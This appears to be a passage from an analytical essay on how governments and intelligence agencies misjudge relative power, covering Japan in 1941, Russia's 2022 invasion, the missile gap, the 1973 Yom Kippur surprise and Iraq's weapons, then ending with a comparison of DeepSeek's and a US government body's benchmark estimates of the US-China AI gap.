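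Prime Minister Konoe tried to get around the system by proposing a meeting with President Roosevelt, where he hoped to reach a compromise and then have the emperor impose it on opponents at home. According to Friar Musings, he let the American ambassador know privately that he would drop Japan's hardest terms. The meeting never took place. Records held by JACAR, a Japanese official archive, show that on 12 October Konoe invited the foreign, army and navy ministers and the head of the planning board to his home to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of war. Ministers were still debating whether to go to war about six weeks after the institute's forecast.

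The government also had an idea for avoiding defeat in a long war. Wada discusses a draft plan for hastening the end of the war, which depended mainly on Germany. The planners hoped that if Germany forced Britain to give in and defeated the Soviet Union, the United States might lose the will to continue. They were in effect hoping for a draw. They expected too much of Germany, but the mistake was not absurd at a time when German armies were deep inside the Soviet Union.

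Whether this was misperception or a knowing gamble depends on how likely Japan's leaders thought an early settlement was. Suppose they were sure they would lose a long war and could succeed only if the Americans settled early. If success is worth 100, defeat 0 and the concessions needed for peace 20, war is the better choice when the chance of an early settlement is above 20 percent. A minister who put that chance at 25 percent would attack even though he expected to lose. If the evidence supported only 5 percent, he would be both gambling knowingly and misjudging the odds.

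Japan's decision looks like a mixture of this kind. The forecasts and the continuing debate make it hard to argue that its leaders had convinced themselves they could outlast the United States. This is evidence against a strong form of the theory that leaders under pressure come to believe a necessary war will succeed. The theory may still explain why they accepted hopeful assumptions about Germany and American resolve, which they needed to justify fighting. They misjudged relative power by overrating Germany's contribution, and an adversary's intentions by underrating American resolve.

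The strategist Jeffrey Record attributes the Axis defeat partly to territorial ambitions that far exceeded Axis strength. Such ambitions show overconfidence only if the leaders thought they were strong enough to achieve them, and many Japanese leaders seem to have suspected that they were not.

### Russia in 2022

Russia had fought Ukraine since 2014, when it took Crimea and backed separatists in the eastern region of Donbas. On 24 February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of what Moscow expected, based on captured Russian orders and data from the Ukrainian general staff. Its four writers describe it as testimony rather than academic scholarship, because two of them took part in Ukraine's wartime decision-making and much of their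 evidence is secret.

Russia planned to defeat Ukraine in ten days, occupy it and be ready to annex it by August. A document captured from one Russian tank army shows that its commanders expected to be clearing up scattered remnants of the Ukrainian forces by the tenth day. Other units had orders to drive along the roads in column and bypass any initial resistance. The Changing Character of War Centre's *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) infers that Moscow had hoped to secure Kyiv in two days, citing an article that a Russian news agency published by accident.

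These expectations depended partly on a judgement about Ukrainian society. Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, had commissioned or drawn on extensive surveys, which suggested that Ukrainians were politically apathetic, distrusted their leaders and worried mainly about the economy. In one pre-invasion poll, 40 percent of respondents were unwilling to serve in the military or otherwise resist an invader. This evidence was real but ambiguous. Most respondents did not expect an invasion, and even if 40 percent of a country will not resist, the rest could still cause an occupier serious trouble.

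The planners also assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops. They underrated a reserve that Ukraine had built up partly by accident. Low pay had led soldiers to leave the army quickly, which weakened its regular units but left many civilians with military training and often recent experience.

Russian leaders were just as confident in their own army. It had been modernising for more than a decade, and General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, assured the security services that it was ready. Russia had also had military successes in Chechnya, Georgia, Crimea and Syria. If its leaders simply expected these successes to continue, their error was unmotivated.

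At least one warning seems to have reached President Putin. BBC News' *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* cites a second report by the same London research institute for the claim that the head of foreign intelligence asked Putin to delay the invasion because his service needed more time to prepare, and that Putin refused. The request doesn't show that the intelligence chief expected defeat, however. He may have thought the plan would work after a few more months of preparation.

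Secrecy kept most people who might have objected from knowing about the plan. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, even deputy heads of branches in the Russian general staff learned of it only days before the invasion, and combat units received their orders hours before they crossed the border. The researchers found no sign that an independent "red team", a group whose job is to look for a plan's weaknesses, had examined it. The secrecy did have a military purpose, since the Russians deceived Ukraine about where the main attack would come.

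The information that did reach Putin was probably too optimistic. The Washington Post's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023) quotes researchers who found that Russian intelligence officers habitually exaggerated their successes and hid their weaknesses from superiors. Officers had also reported that their network of agents in Ukraine would actively support an invasion. Putin may therefore have made a reasonable inference from bad reports, written by people who had a motive to please him. He was still responsible for a system that rewarded such reports, and his own beliefs were similarly optimistic. In July 2021 he published an essay claiming that Ukrainians saw Russians favourably and belonged to the same civilisation.

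Zabrodskyi and colleagues think Russia's plan could have succeeded if the Russians had executed it competently. Their deception gave them a 12-to-1 advantage in forces north of Kyiv, and in the south they occupied a large area despite having little popular support. Russia's failure therefore does not prove that its leaders were wrong to think they would probably win.

The stronger evidence is that Russian leaders prepared only for a quick victory. The plan had no alternative course of action and no point at which commanders would check whether it was working. A government that gave itself a 70 percent chance of a quick victory would have had good reason to plan for the other 30 percent. Russian leaders seem to have been far too certain, whatever their real chances were, so overprecision is easier to establish here than overestimation.

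### Why Western analysts made a similar mistake

Many Western experts also expected a quick Russian victory. In their report *The Russia-Ukraine War*, O'Brien and Eliot Cohen argue that these experts grossly overestimated Russia's forces, dismissed Ukraine's chances and were remarkably sure of themselves. Some analysts had argued for years against sending Ukraine important weapons because it would lose too quickly to use them, and O'Brien thinks this pessimism limited military aid before the invasion.

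In the foreword to the same report, excerpted by the National Institute for Public Policy, Strachan traces part of the mistake to how analysts counted forces. They usually began with an annual reference book that lists each country's troops and equipment. On paper, Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000 and 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160. These totals didn't measure morale or will, and they were a poor guide to how many troops would fight. Russia had massed about 175,000 soldiers on the border, fewer than Ukraine's whole active force, for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres.

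Strachan may take this point too far. He writes that Russia never achieved a local superiority of 3 to 1, the ratio an attacker needs according to a popular rule of thumb. This is hard to reconcile with the 12-to-1 Russian advantage north of Kyiv that Zabrodskyi and colleagues report. If they are right, the analysts who feared for the capital had a better case than he acknowledges.

Analysts also made mistakes by applying America's experience to Russia. They expected an opening air campaign of "shock and awe", an American doctrine from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many also expected Russia to win the conventional war quickly and then face a long insurgency, as the United States had in Iraq and Afghanistan. They paid little attention to the possibility that Ukraine would combine regular defence with guerrilla methods from the start.

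Some of the missing information was available to Western governments. Soldiers from Britain, Canada and the United States had spent years training Ukrainian units and knew how much the units had improved. In Britain, at least, officials filed the trainers' reports under defence cooperation and did not pass them to those who assessed the likely course of a war. Several academic specialists had also published cautious accounts of Russia's military reforms before 2022, but these had little influence.

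Western analysts did not share Moscow's desire for an easy conquest, and many wanted Ukraine to survive. If they also overrated the Russian army, wishful thinking cannot be the only cause of the error. Simple counts of equipment, recent Russian successes and ignorance of Ukraine could have misled people on both sides.

The comparison is less clear because the outsiders were not neutral. Strachan thinks that NATO members emphasised Russia's strength partly to justify spending more on their own defence. If so, Moscow and its opponents may have made the same mistake from different motives. The outsiders' judgements were also not fully independent of Russia's. Gerasimov told British officials that his forces had reached conventional parity with those of the United States, and Western analysts may have taken some of Russia's claims at face value.

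Western analysts and Moscow also made different mistakes about the Ukrainians. Western analysts who predicted an insurgency expected Ukrainians to resist after losing the conventional war, while Moscow expected most of them to submit. Putin's wishes and beliefs seem most relevant to Moscow's error, because outsiders with access to much of the same public evidence did not generally share it. They explain less of the misjudgment of the Russian army's strength, because Western analysts did about as badly on that question.

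This fits poorly with the theory of positive illusions, which implies that third parties should judge a war better than the participants do. The result is not decisive, because Western governments were far from neutral and the Russian government knew things about its own army that they did not.

Some Russia specialists have defended their profession. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) admits shock at Russia's performance, but begins its explanation with Moscow's own assumptions and warns against sweeping conclusions about Russian military power. Analysts who did not know how poor the invasion plan was could have assessed the army fairly and still predicted the wrong result. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replies to O'Brien and Cohen that wars are inherently hard to predict. This is a reasonable defence of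 analysts who predicted the wrong outcome, but not of those who were certain about it.

### What cases can hide

Historians usually choose these cases because a war took place and someone lost it. In his RSIS article, Johnson quotes Stephen Van Evera's finding that at least some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. This doesn't establish that false optimism makes war more likely, because it might have been just as common in crises that ended peacefully. Suppose that 20 of 100 crises led to war, and that historians found false optimism in 18 of those 20 and in 72 of the 80 that ended peacefully. One crisis in five would then have led to war, with or without false optimism. Finding "some" false optimism is also unsurprising, since a war between several great powers involves hundreds of officials and at least a few of them will probably have been too hopeful.

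Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. If a leader has ten advisers, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of predicting disaster before any war, regardless of its real prospects, at least one will predict disaster 89 percent of the time. If the war goes badly, a historian who searches the archives will usually find a warning that the leader ignored, even though the advisers had no foresight. To judge whether the leader should have listened, the historian would need to know how often the same adviser had wrongly predicted disaster before.

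Whether a leader seems to have been overconfident can also depend on when historians make the judgment. If Kyiv had fallen in the first week, the FSB's surveys might now seem perceptive and the head of foreign intelligence too timid. Strachan concedes that some pre-war predictions about Ukraine began to look better in 2024, in the war's third year.

Confident statements may also be bluffs. A general has reason to tell foreign officers that his army is among the best in the world, whatever he privately thinks. Even secret documents can give a false impression of confidence. A Japanese policy paper of 2 July 1941 declared that the country would not shrink from war with Britain and the United States, which a historian could easily read as overconfidence. According to Moriyama, most of the army and navy were not prepared for such a war. They included the phrase to win over the foreign minister,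 who had been refusing to negotiate the more limited expansion they wanted unless they agreed to attack Singapore.

The risks leaders take are often better evidence of their beliefs than what they write. Russian commanders who sent columns down open roads risked their own soldiers on the assumption that Ukraine would hardly fight back. But actions can mislead too if leaders acted out of fear of decline rather than confidence in their own strength.

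## Intelligence estimates that got the rival wrong

Western analysts overrated Russia's army in 2022, and many analysts before them had also overrated a rival. American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated the Soviet Union's long-range missile force in the late 1950s and Iraq's weapons in 2002. These mistakes seem to conflict with the theory of overconfidence, which predicts that governments will underrate their rivals. But Israeli intelligence made the kind of mistake the theory predicts in October 1973, when it discounted signs of an attack by enemies it thought too weak to start a war.

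### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs ready by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961 (Garthoff, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*), but the Soviets had only four in mid-1961.

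The agencies issued joint forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates, but an agency that disagreed could add its own figures in a footnote. The February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (published by the State Department's Office of the Historian), already contained a sharp dissent from the Air Force. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), compares the forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

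| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Director of Central Intelligence | – | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | – | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | – | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
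| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| Actual number | | 4 | 91 |

The agencies could monitor test flights, so they knew a good deal about the missile itself but very little about how many the Soviets were building. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, called the evidence on production "fragmentary and equivocal" in a February 1961 briefing note. In the note, which survives in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Kent explained that he would have preferred to give no numbers but thought the threat too serious to leave them out.

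The agencies did lower their forecasts when evidence came in. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, and the agencies agreed. But because the Soviets kept testing the missile, the agencies still assumed they would deploy it widely. Soviet leaders had actually decided to field only a handful and wait for a better model. The first was enormous and could not be kept fuelled for long.

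CIA analysts were also puzzled that nobody had identified a single launch site outside the test range, because they calculated from American experience that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Most of the agencies decided that this proved little, since American spy planes had not covered much of the country. Army intelligence disagreed, arguing in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that much of the evidence was negative and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

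The Army's logic was sound, but how much weight it deserved depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that the programme is large. She thinks a search would find nothing 40 percent of the time if the programme were large, and 95 percent of the time if it were small. If the search finds nothing, her confidence should fall to about 63 percent. If she instead thought the search would miss a large programme 90 percent of the time, her confidence should fall only to 79 percent. The Americans lost their best chance to settle the matter on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane whose targets included two suspected launch complexes.

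In August 1960, satellites replaced U-2 planes as the source of photographs of Soviet territory. In 1961, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax. By September of that year, U.S. intelligence agencies had seen enough launch sites under construction in satellite photographs to estimate the current Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high.

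### Why the forecasts were too high

The Air Force, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat, and it gave the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter note that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force also kept its own list of suspected launch sites and shared the evidence only after an interagency committee demanded it. When a working group checked about 95 possible sites, it could confirm only the known test range.

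Self-interest explains the disagreement among the services better than it explains the error they shared. In February 1960 the Air Force expected 185 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, and the Army and Navy expected about 140. Even if self-interest caused the whole difference, it would account for only 45 launchers of the Air Force's 181-launcher error. It could account for much more of the error for mid-1963. The Air Force's August 1960 forecast for that date was 500 launchers higher than the Army and Navy's, and 609 higher than the true number.

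The Air Force may also have sincerely disagreed about Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief thought the Soviets wanted decisive military superiority, while most other agencies thought they wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and to strike first if war seemed imminent. The Air Force kept dissenting after the satellite evidence arrived, which is consistent with either motivated bias or a stubbornly held belief.

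Soviet boasting had some effect on American estimates. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this exaggeration as fact in a paper that June. But the highest forecast came more than a year before the speech, so the speech cannot have caused it. Analysts also did not believe everything Khrushchev said. When he announced in January 1960 that he had about 3.6 million troops, the Americans at first kept their higher estimate of 4.3 million, but a review soon found his figure substantially correct.

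Garthoff blames the inflated ICBM forecasts on thin evidence and a habit of assuming the worst. Analysts thought that underestimating the Soviets could bring disaster, while overestimating them would only mean "over insurance". This is the best explanation for those forecasts, but it does not explain why the estimates of shorter-range weapons were too low. In 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to deploy about 250 launchers for missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, but the force eventually reached 709.

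American analysts seem to have misjudged the Soviets partly through mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival sees the world as one's own side does. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* argues that they expected the Soviets to follow the American lead in intercontinental weapons and to match American industry. Soviet planners, who remembered the German invasion of 1941, worried more about their own region. British intelligence worked from very similar evidence but different assumptions, and it was more accurate about intercontinental missiles, though poor on medium-range ones. The analysts' assumptions therefore did much to determine the direction of a large error that thin evidence had made possible.

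In *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA later called the forecasts "reasonable, although erroneous." That seems fair for the first two years but generous for 1960, when the forecasters should have given more weight to the failure to find launch sites.

In the 1960s the error reversed. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that estimates in that decade failed to foresee how much the Soviets would sacrifice to match American missiles. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) complained that a myth of constant American overestimation arose just as the United States was underestimating Soviet deployments, and that the underestimates lasted much longer than the missile gap. Analysts who lag behind events would underestimate a growing force.

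### October 1973

Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a major war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This theory later became known as "the conception". Egypt still lacked the aircraft, so war looked unlikely. The theory was based on good information about what Egyptian leaders had thought earlier, but President Anwar Sadat had since decided to attack without waiting for the weapons.

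Israel received many warnings. King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Prime Minister Golda Meir on 25 September and told her that Syria's army was in position to attack. Photographs showed a huge Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal. In the last two days before the war, Soviet advisers' families hurriedly left Egypt and Syria. A well-placed Egyptian source warned the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, on the night of 5 October, and Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon.

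Israeli analysts had reliable warnings before the 1973 war but misread them. INSS (2025), an Israeli security institute, contrasts this with Roberta Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor, in which the Americans lacked concrete warnings and failed to pick out the important signals from the noise. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, likewise argues that Israeli intelligence put its preconception ahead of ample evidence.

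Most of the signs had an innocent explanation, although the departure of the Soviet families was much harder to explain. Egypt was holding a large exercise, and Syria might have been preparing for an Israeli raid after an air battle in September. Israel had also called up some reserves that May, at considerable cost, and no war had followed.

Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003), in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, trace the failure partly to the personalities of senior intelligence officers. People with a high need for cognitive closure want a definite answer and dislike ambiguity, so they tend to seize on an early answer and then stop considering evidence against it. In this account, the officers settled on the accepted view that war was unlikely, and contrary information no longer affected them.

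This motivated bias is unusual because it serves a wish for certainty, not for any particular answer. It could just as easily have led the officers to fix on a false belief that war was coming. The account fits the record well, but nobody measured the officers' need for closure before the war. Historians who already know that an officer dismissed a correct warning may be too quick to call him closed-minded. Bar-Joseph also argues, in a book that INSS's *Sudden Attack* reviews, that failures of warning often begin with deliberate acts by the heads of intelligence organisations.

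The same review describes the confidence and arrogance that followed Israel's quick victory in 1967. This made the conception easier to believe, because a government that expects to win easily may assume that its rival expects to lose and will therefore stay at peace. But Sadat wanted to seize a strip of land across the canal and force a return to diplomacy, which did not require defeating Israel. Israel was not badly wrong to believe it would win a full-scale war, since it recovered and had troops on the Egyptian side of the canal by the time of the ceasefire. But it underrated what Egypt could achieve in a limited attack and misread what Egypt wanted.

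### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

Jervis studied this failure in the article *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), which reviewed the official inquiries, and in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He thinks the analysts were wrong but made mostly reasonable inferences. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and had obstructed inspectors for years. It was hard to see why Saddam Hussein would endure sanctions and risk an invasion if he had nothing to hide.

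Saddam apparently wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Suppose an analyst starts out 60 percent sure that Iraq has them, and thinks an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time and a disarmed one only 20 percent of the time. Obstruction should raise her confidence to 87 percent. If she allows that a disarmed Iraq might be bluffing and raises the second figure to 60 percent, her confidence should rise only to 69 percent. Either way, she would still think Iraq probably had weapons. Jervis similarly concludes that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but would probably not have led them to the right answer.

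He gives political pressure a secondary role. Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of the book, quotes him as calling the charge of politicisation "a barrier to more careful thought". Bad management also mattered. The CIA thought Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly insisted that the tubes were poorly suited to this. The CIA's director, George Tenet, failed to resolve the dispute properly.

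In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner argues that politicisation can distort intelligence estimates. He says leaders who have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy want intelligence agencies to endorse it, because the public assumes that the agencies have secret information. Leaders are most likely to apply pressure when opposition at home is strong. The agencies' judgements on Iraq were fairly cautious until 2002, but became firmer as the White House made its public case for war. The agencies failed to reconsider them after United Nations inspectors returned that November and found no weapons.

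Jervis argues that if politicisation explained the agencies' views, those views should have moved towards what the administration wanted. The administration also wanted to hear that Saddam was working with terrorists, but the CIA resisted on that question. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* quotes this argument and disputes it.

This is good evidence that officials could not simply dictate conclusions. It is weaker evidence against Rovner, because pressure should work best where analysts already lean the way their leaders want. An analyst who thinks Iraq probably has weapons can drop the word "probably" without feeling dishonest. She would find it much harder to assert that Iraq has a link with terrorists if she doubts it.

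Rovner's evidence about timing is also ambiguous. The agencies wrote the October estimate in a few weeks, and in their haste they could have left out some doubts. They may have discounted the inspectors' results because they already believed that Iraq was good at hiding things. But it's suspicious that their certainty rose faster than their evidence. Jervis's account explains well why analysts believed Iraq had weapons, and political pressure probably helps explain why they were so sure.

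### Threat inflation and overconfidence

The missile gap and the Iraq estimate still seem to count against the theory that governments are overconfident.

The usual reply is that an intelligence agency can overrate a rival's forces while leaders overrate their own chances. Before the invasion of Iraq, the American government overrated Iraq's forces, and its leaders expected to stabilise the country easily. Jervis's theory about policies that leaders see as necessary predicts this combination, because a leader who wants to justify a war needs to believe both that the rival is too dangerous to leave alone and that the war will go well.

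*The Limits of Intelligence*, a Wilson Quarterly summary of Jervis's views, explains that presidents want to see one policy as clearly better than the alternatives, with fewer drawbacks, so even reassuring news can be unwelcome. When the CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that a defeat in Vietnam would not cause other countries to fall, he did not appreciate it, presumably because it weakened the case for fighting.

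Intelligence agencies have their own reasons to exaggerate threats. Suppose an analyst expects nine times as much blame for missing a real threat as for raising a false alarm. She minimises her expected blame by warning whenever she thinks the chance of a threat is above 10 percent. She may judge the odds accurately, but a minister who takes her warnings to mean that an attack is likely will overrate the danger. Budgets can also encourage exaggeration, as they may have done for the Air Force in 1960.

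But these incentives do not reliably lead analysts to exaggerate a threat. Israeli analysts in 1973 faced far more blame for missing a war than for another false alarm, and they still played down the danger. The American agencies that overestimated Soviet ICBMs also underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles. They later underestimated ICBMs too, although the fear and the risk of blame remained.

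Scholars can explain any error after the fact because they have so many motives to choose from. They can say that an agency overrated a rival out of fear or underrated it out of complacency, and that a leader who did either was serving his policy. Explanations based on motive can be tested only if scholars specify in advance who is making the judgement, what they stand to gain and which way they should err. If motives cause these errors, a military service should give its highest forecasts for the rival weapons that would justify its own programmes. A leader should become both more alarmed about a rival and more optimistic about fighting it as he becomes more committed to a war. The Air Force's forecasts fit the first prediction. Nobody seems to have tested the second on a fair sample of leaders, including those who considered a war and decided against it.

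### Competing teams and devil's advocates

In 1976 the Ford administration let a group of outside experts, Team B, challenge the CIA's assessments of Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the exercise with exposing mirror-imaging, rivalry between agencies and a habit of assessing each Soviet weapon in isolation. War on the Rocks accuses Team B of spreading a myth of Soviet advantage.

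Team B was right that mirror-imaging had misled the CIA, but its own reasoning was sometimes worse. It found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that they might have done so anyway. Members of the panel on Soviet objectives had been chosen for their hawkish views, so the exercise could push the official estimate in only one direction. A fairer competition would have included a team of doves. Rovner treats the exercise as another case of politicisation.

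Even balanced competition between agencies may not produce a better estimate. The agencies competed throughout the missile gap, and in August 1960 their three forecasts for mid-1963 were 200, 400 and 700 launchers. All were too high, and President Eisenhower could not be sure that the Army and Navy were closest. The agencies agreed much more closely once they had satellite photographs.

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not he believes it. After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit for this purpose. The unit did not prevent another surprise attack on 7 October 2023, though it may have improved many assessments that outsiders never saw. An obvious weakness is that colleagues know the advocate is only doing his job. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups came up with better solutions when a member sincerely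 disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. The missile gap also shows that sincere dissent can be valuable. The Army's footnote about negative evidence was the best argument anyone made against the forecasts, though the Army also had an interest in making it.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite answer. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In October 1973, the Egyptian build-up would have counted for little because it fitted both an exercise and an attack, while the hurried departure of the Soviet families would have counted against an exercise.

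The method has done poorly in trials, although it sounds sensible. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned it with others from the same cohort who used no particular method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. One likely problem is that analysts using the method count inconsistencies without guidance on how much each should change a probability.

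Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, and then averaging them across analysts, helped far more, cutting the average error by 61 percent. But the task had a known correct answer, unlike most real intelligence questions. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares. The average of the three missile forecasts of August 1960 was 433, almost five times the true number.

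### Net assessment

During the missile gap debate, intelligence agencies estimated Soviet forces and left the comparison with American forces to others. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress in 1959 that the Soviets might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, finds that during his presidential campaign John F. Kennedy consistently misrepresented the trend.

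Net assessment compares both sides' strengths, weaknesses and likely development in a single study, so it is the remedy aimed most directly at misjudged relative power. The Pentagon created its Office of Net Assessment in 1973, under Andrew Marshall, to give the defence secretary independent assessments of the competition with the Soviet Union (CNAS, 2025).

Krepinevich, who used to work at the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, credits it in *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* with foreseeing China's military challenge decades ahead, with only a dozen or so staff and a research budget of about $20 million. The Strategy Bridge credits it with finding Soviet weaknesses that the United States could exploit, such as Moscow's willingness to spend heavily on air defences. But the Soviets had favoured air defences since 1945, so it's hard to know how much of that spending American strategy caused.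 Senator Chuck Grassley called the office "wasteful and ineffective", according to The Blaze's *Hegseth razing Pentagon's future-focused think tank*. Neither its admirers nor its critics have proved their case, because much of its work is secret and nobody has published a measure of how accurate its forecasts were.

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close the Office of Net Assessment, reassign its staff and cancel its contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). A spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to fit the department's priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). The office seems to have returned in a weaker form. Kris Yotam's wiki's *Office of Net Assessment* cites a Washington Post report of 24 October 2025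 headlined "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment". But in August 2026 the Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026) still listed Net Assessment among former and disestablished positions. Both could be true if the office exists but no longer has a director of the same rank.

### Why failures will continue

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that governments can reduce intelligence failures but can't eliminate them. The evidence in a crisis is usually ambiguous, and leaders often ignore good analysis. Most reforms also increase the risk of one kind of error while reducing another. Devil's advocates, for instance, may raise so many unlikely dangers that people stop listening.

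Suppose four out of 100 crises lead to an attack. An agency that warns only on strong evidence might catch three of them and raise ten false alarms. If it lowers its standard, it might catch all four but raise 29 false alarms. Each false alarm costs money and makes leaders less likely to act on the next warning, as may have happened in Israel after May 1973. Better evidence, such as satellite photographs, can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, but a reorganisation that leaves the evidence unchanged may only reduce one by increasing the other. Contributors to an ISSF roundtable on a later book by Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott similarly criticise the American belief that reorganisation will end intelligence failures.

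If Betts is right, governments should also prepare for their estimates to be wrong. Israel held the Suez Canal in 1973 with a small garrison because it expected enough warning to call up its reserves. A larger force would have been expensive, but it would have made the analysts' mistake much less dangerous.

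## Conflicting measurements of the AI gap between the United States and China

During the missile gap, American analysts had to estimate a Soviet force they could barely see. Analysts comparing American and Chinese AI have much better evidence, because many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Even so, estimates of the AI gap published in 2026 ranged from a few weeks to nine months, and some of the conflicting estimates were for the same model.

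### DeepSeek's tests and the government's

In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, American models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested V4 Pro and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's data.

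CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five subjects.

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
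| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, all in science or mathematics and mostly by narrow margins. It did much worse in cyber and abstract reasoning, and on one of the software tests. Using real results, an admirer could publish only the mathematics scores and say that V4 Pro had overtaken Opus 4.6, while a critic could publish only the cyber score and say that it was far behind.

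To combine the results, CAISI borrows a method from exam research. It treats models as students and assumes that a model's chance of completing a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model has a 50 percent chance when the two are equal. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, giving the five subjects equal weight. The lag is then roughly the time since an American model first reached the same ability.

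CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. A company reporting on its own model can choose tests after seeing the scores, and readers usually cannot tell whether it did.

Two of CAISI's tests also used questions that were not public. CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. The other was a version of ARC-AGI-2 that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps largely private. Such tests are useful because a model may have seen a public test's questions during training, which can raise its score without making it more capable.

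However, critics cannot check whether the hidden questions are fair or marked correctly. This complaint is strongest for PortBench, which CAISI still had not released in July. But V4 Pro also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which an outside foundation controls, and on the cyber benchmark, which CAISI describes as public. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, so it probably ran the model properly.

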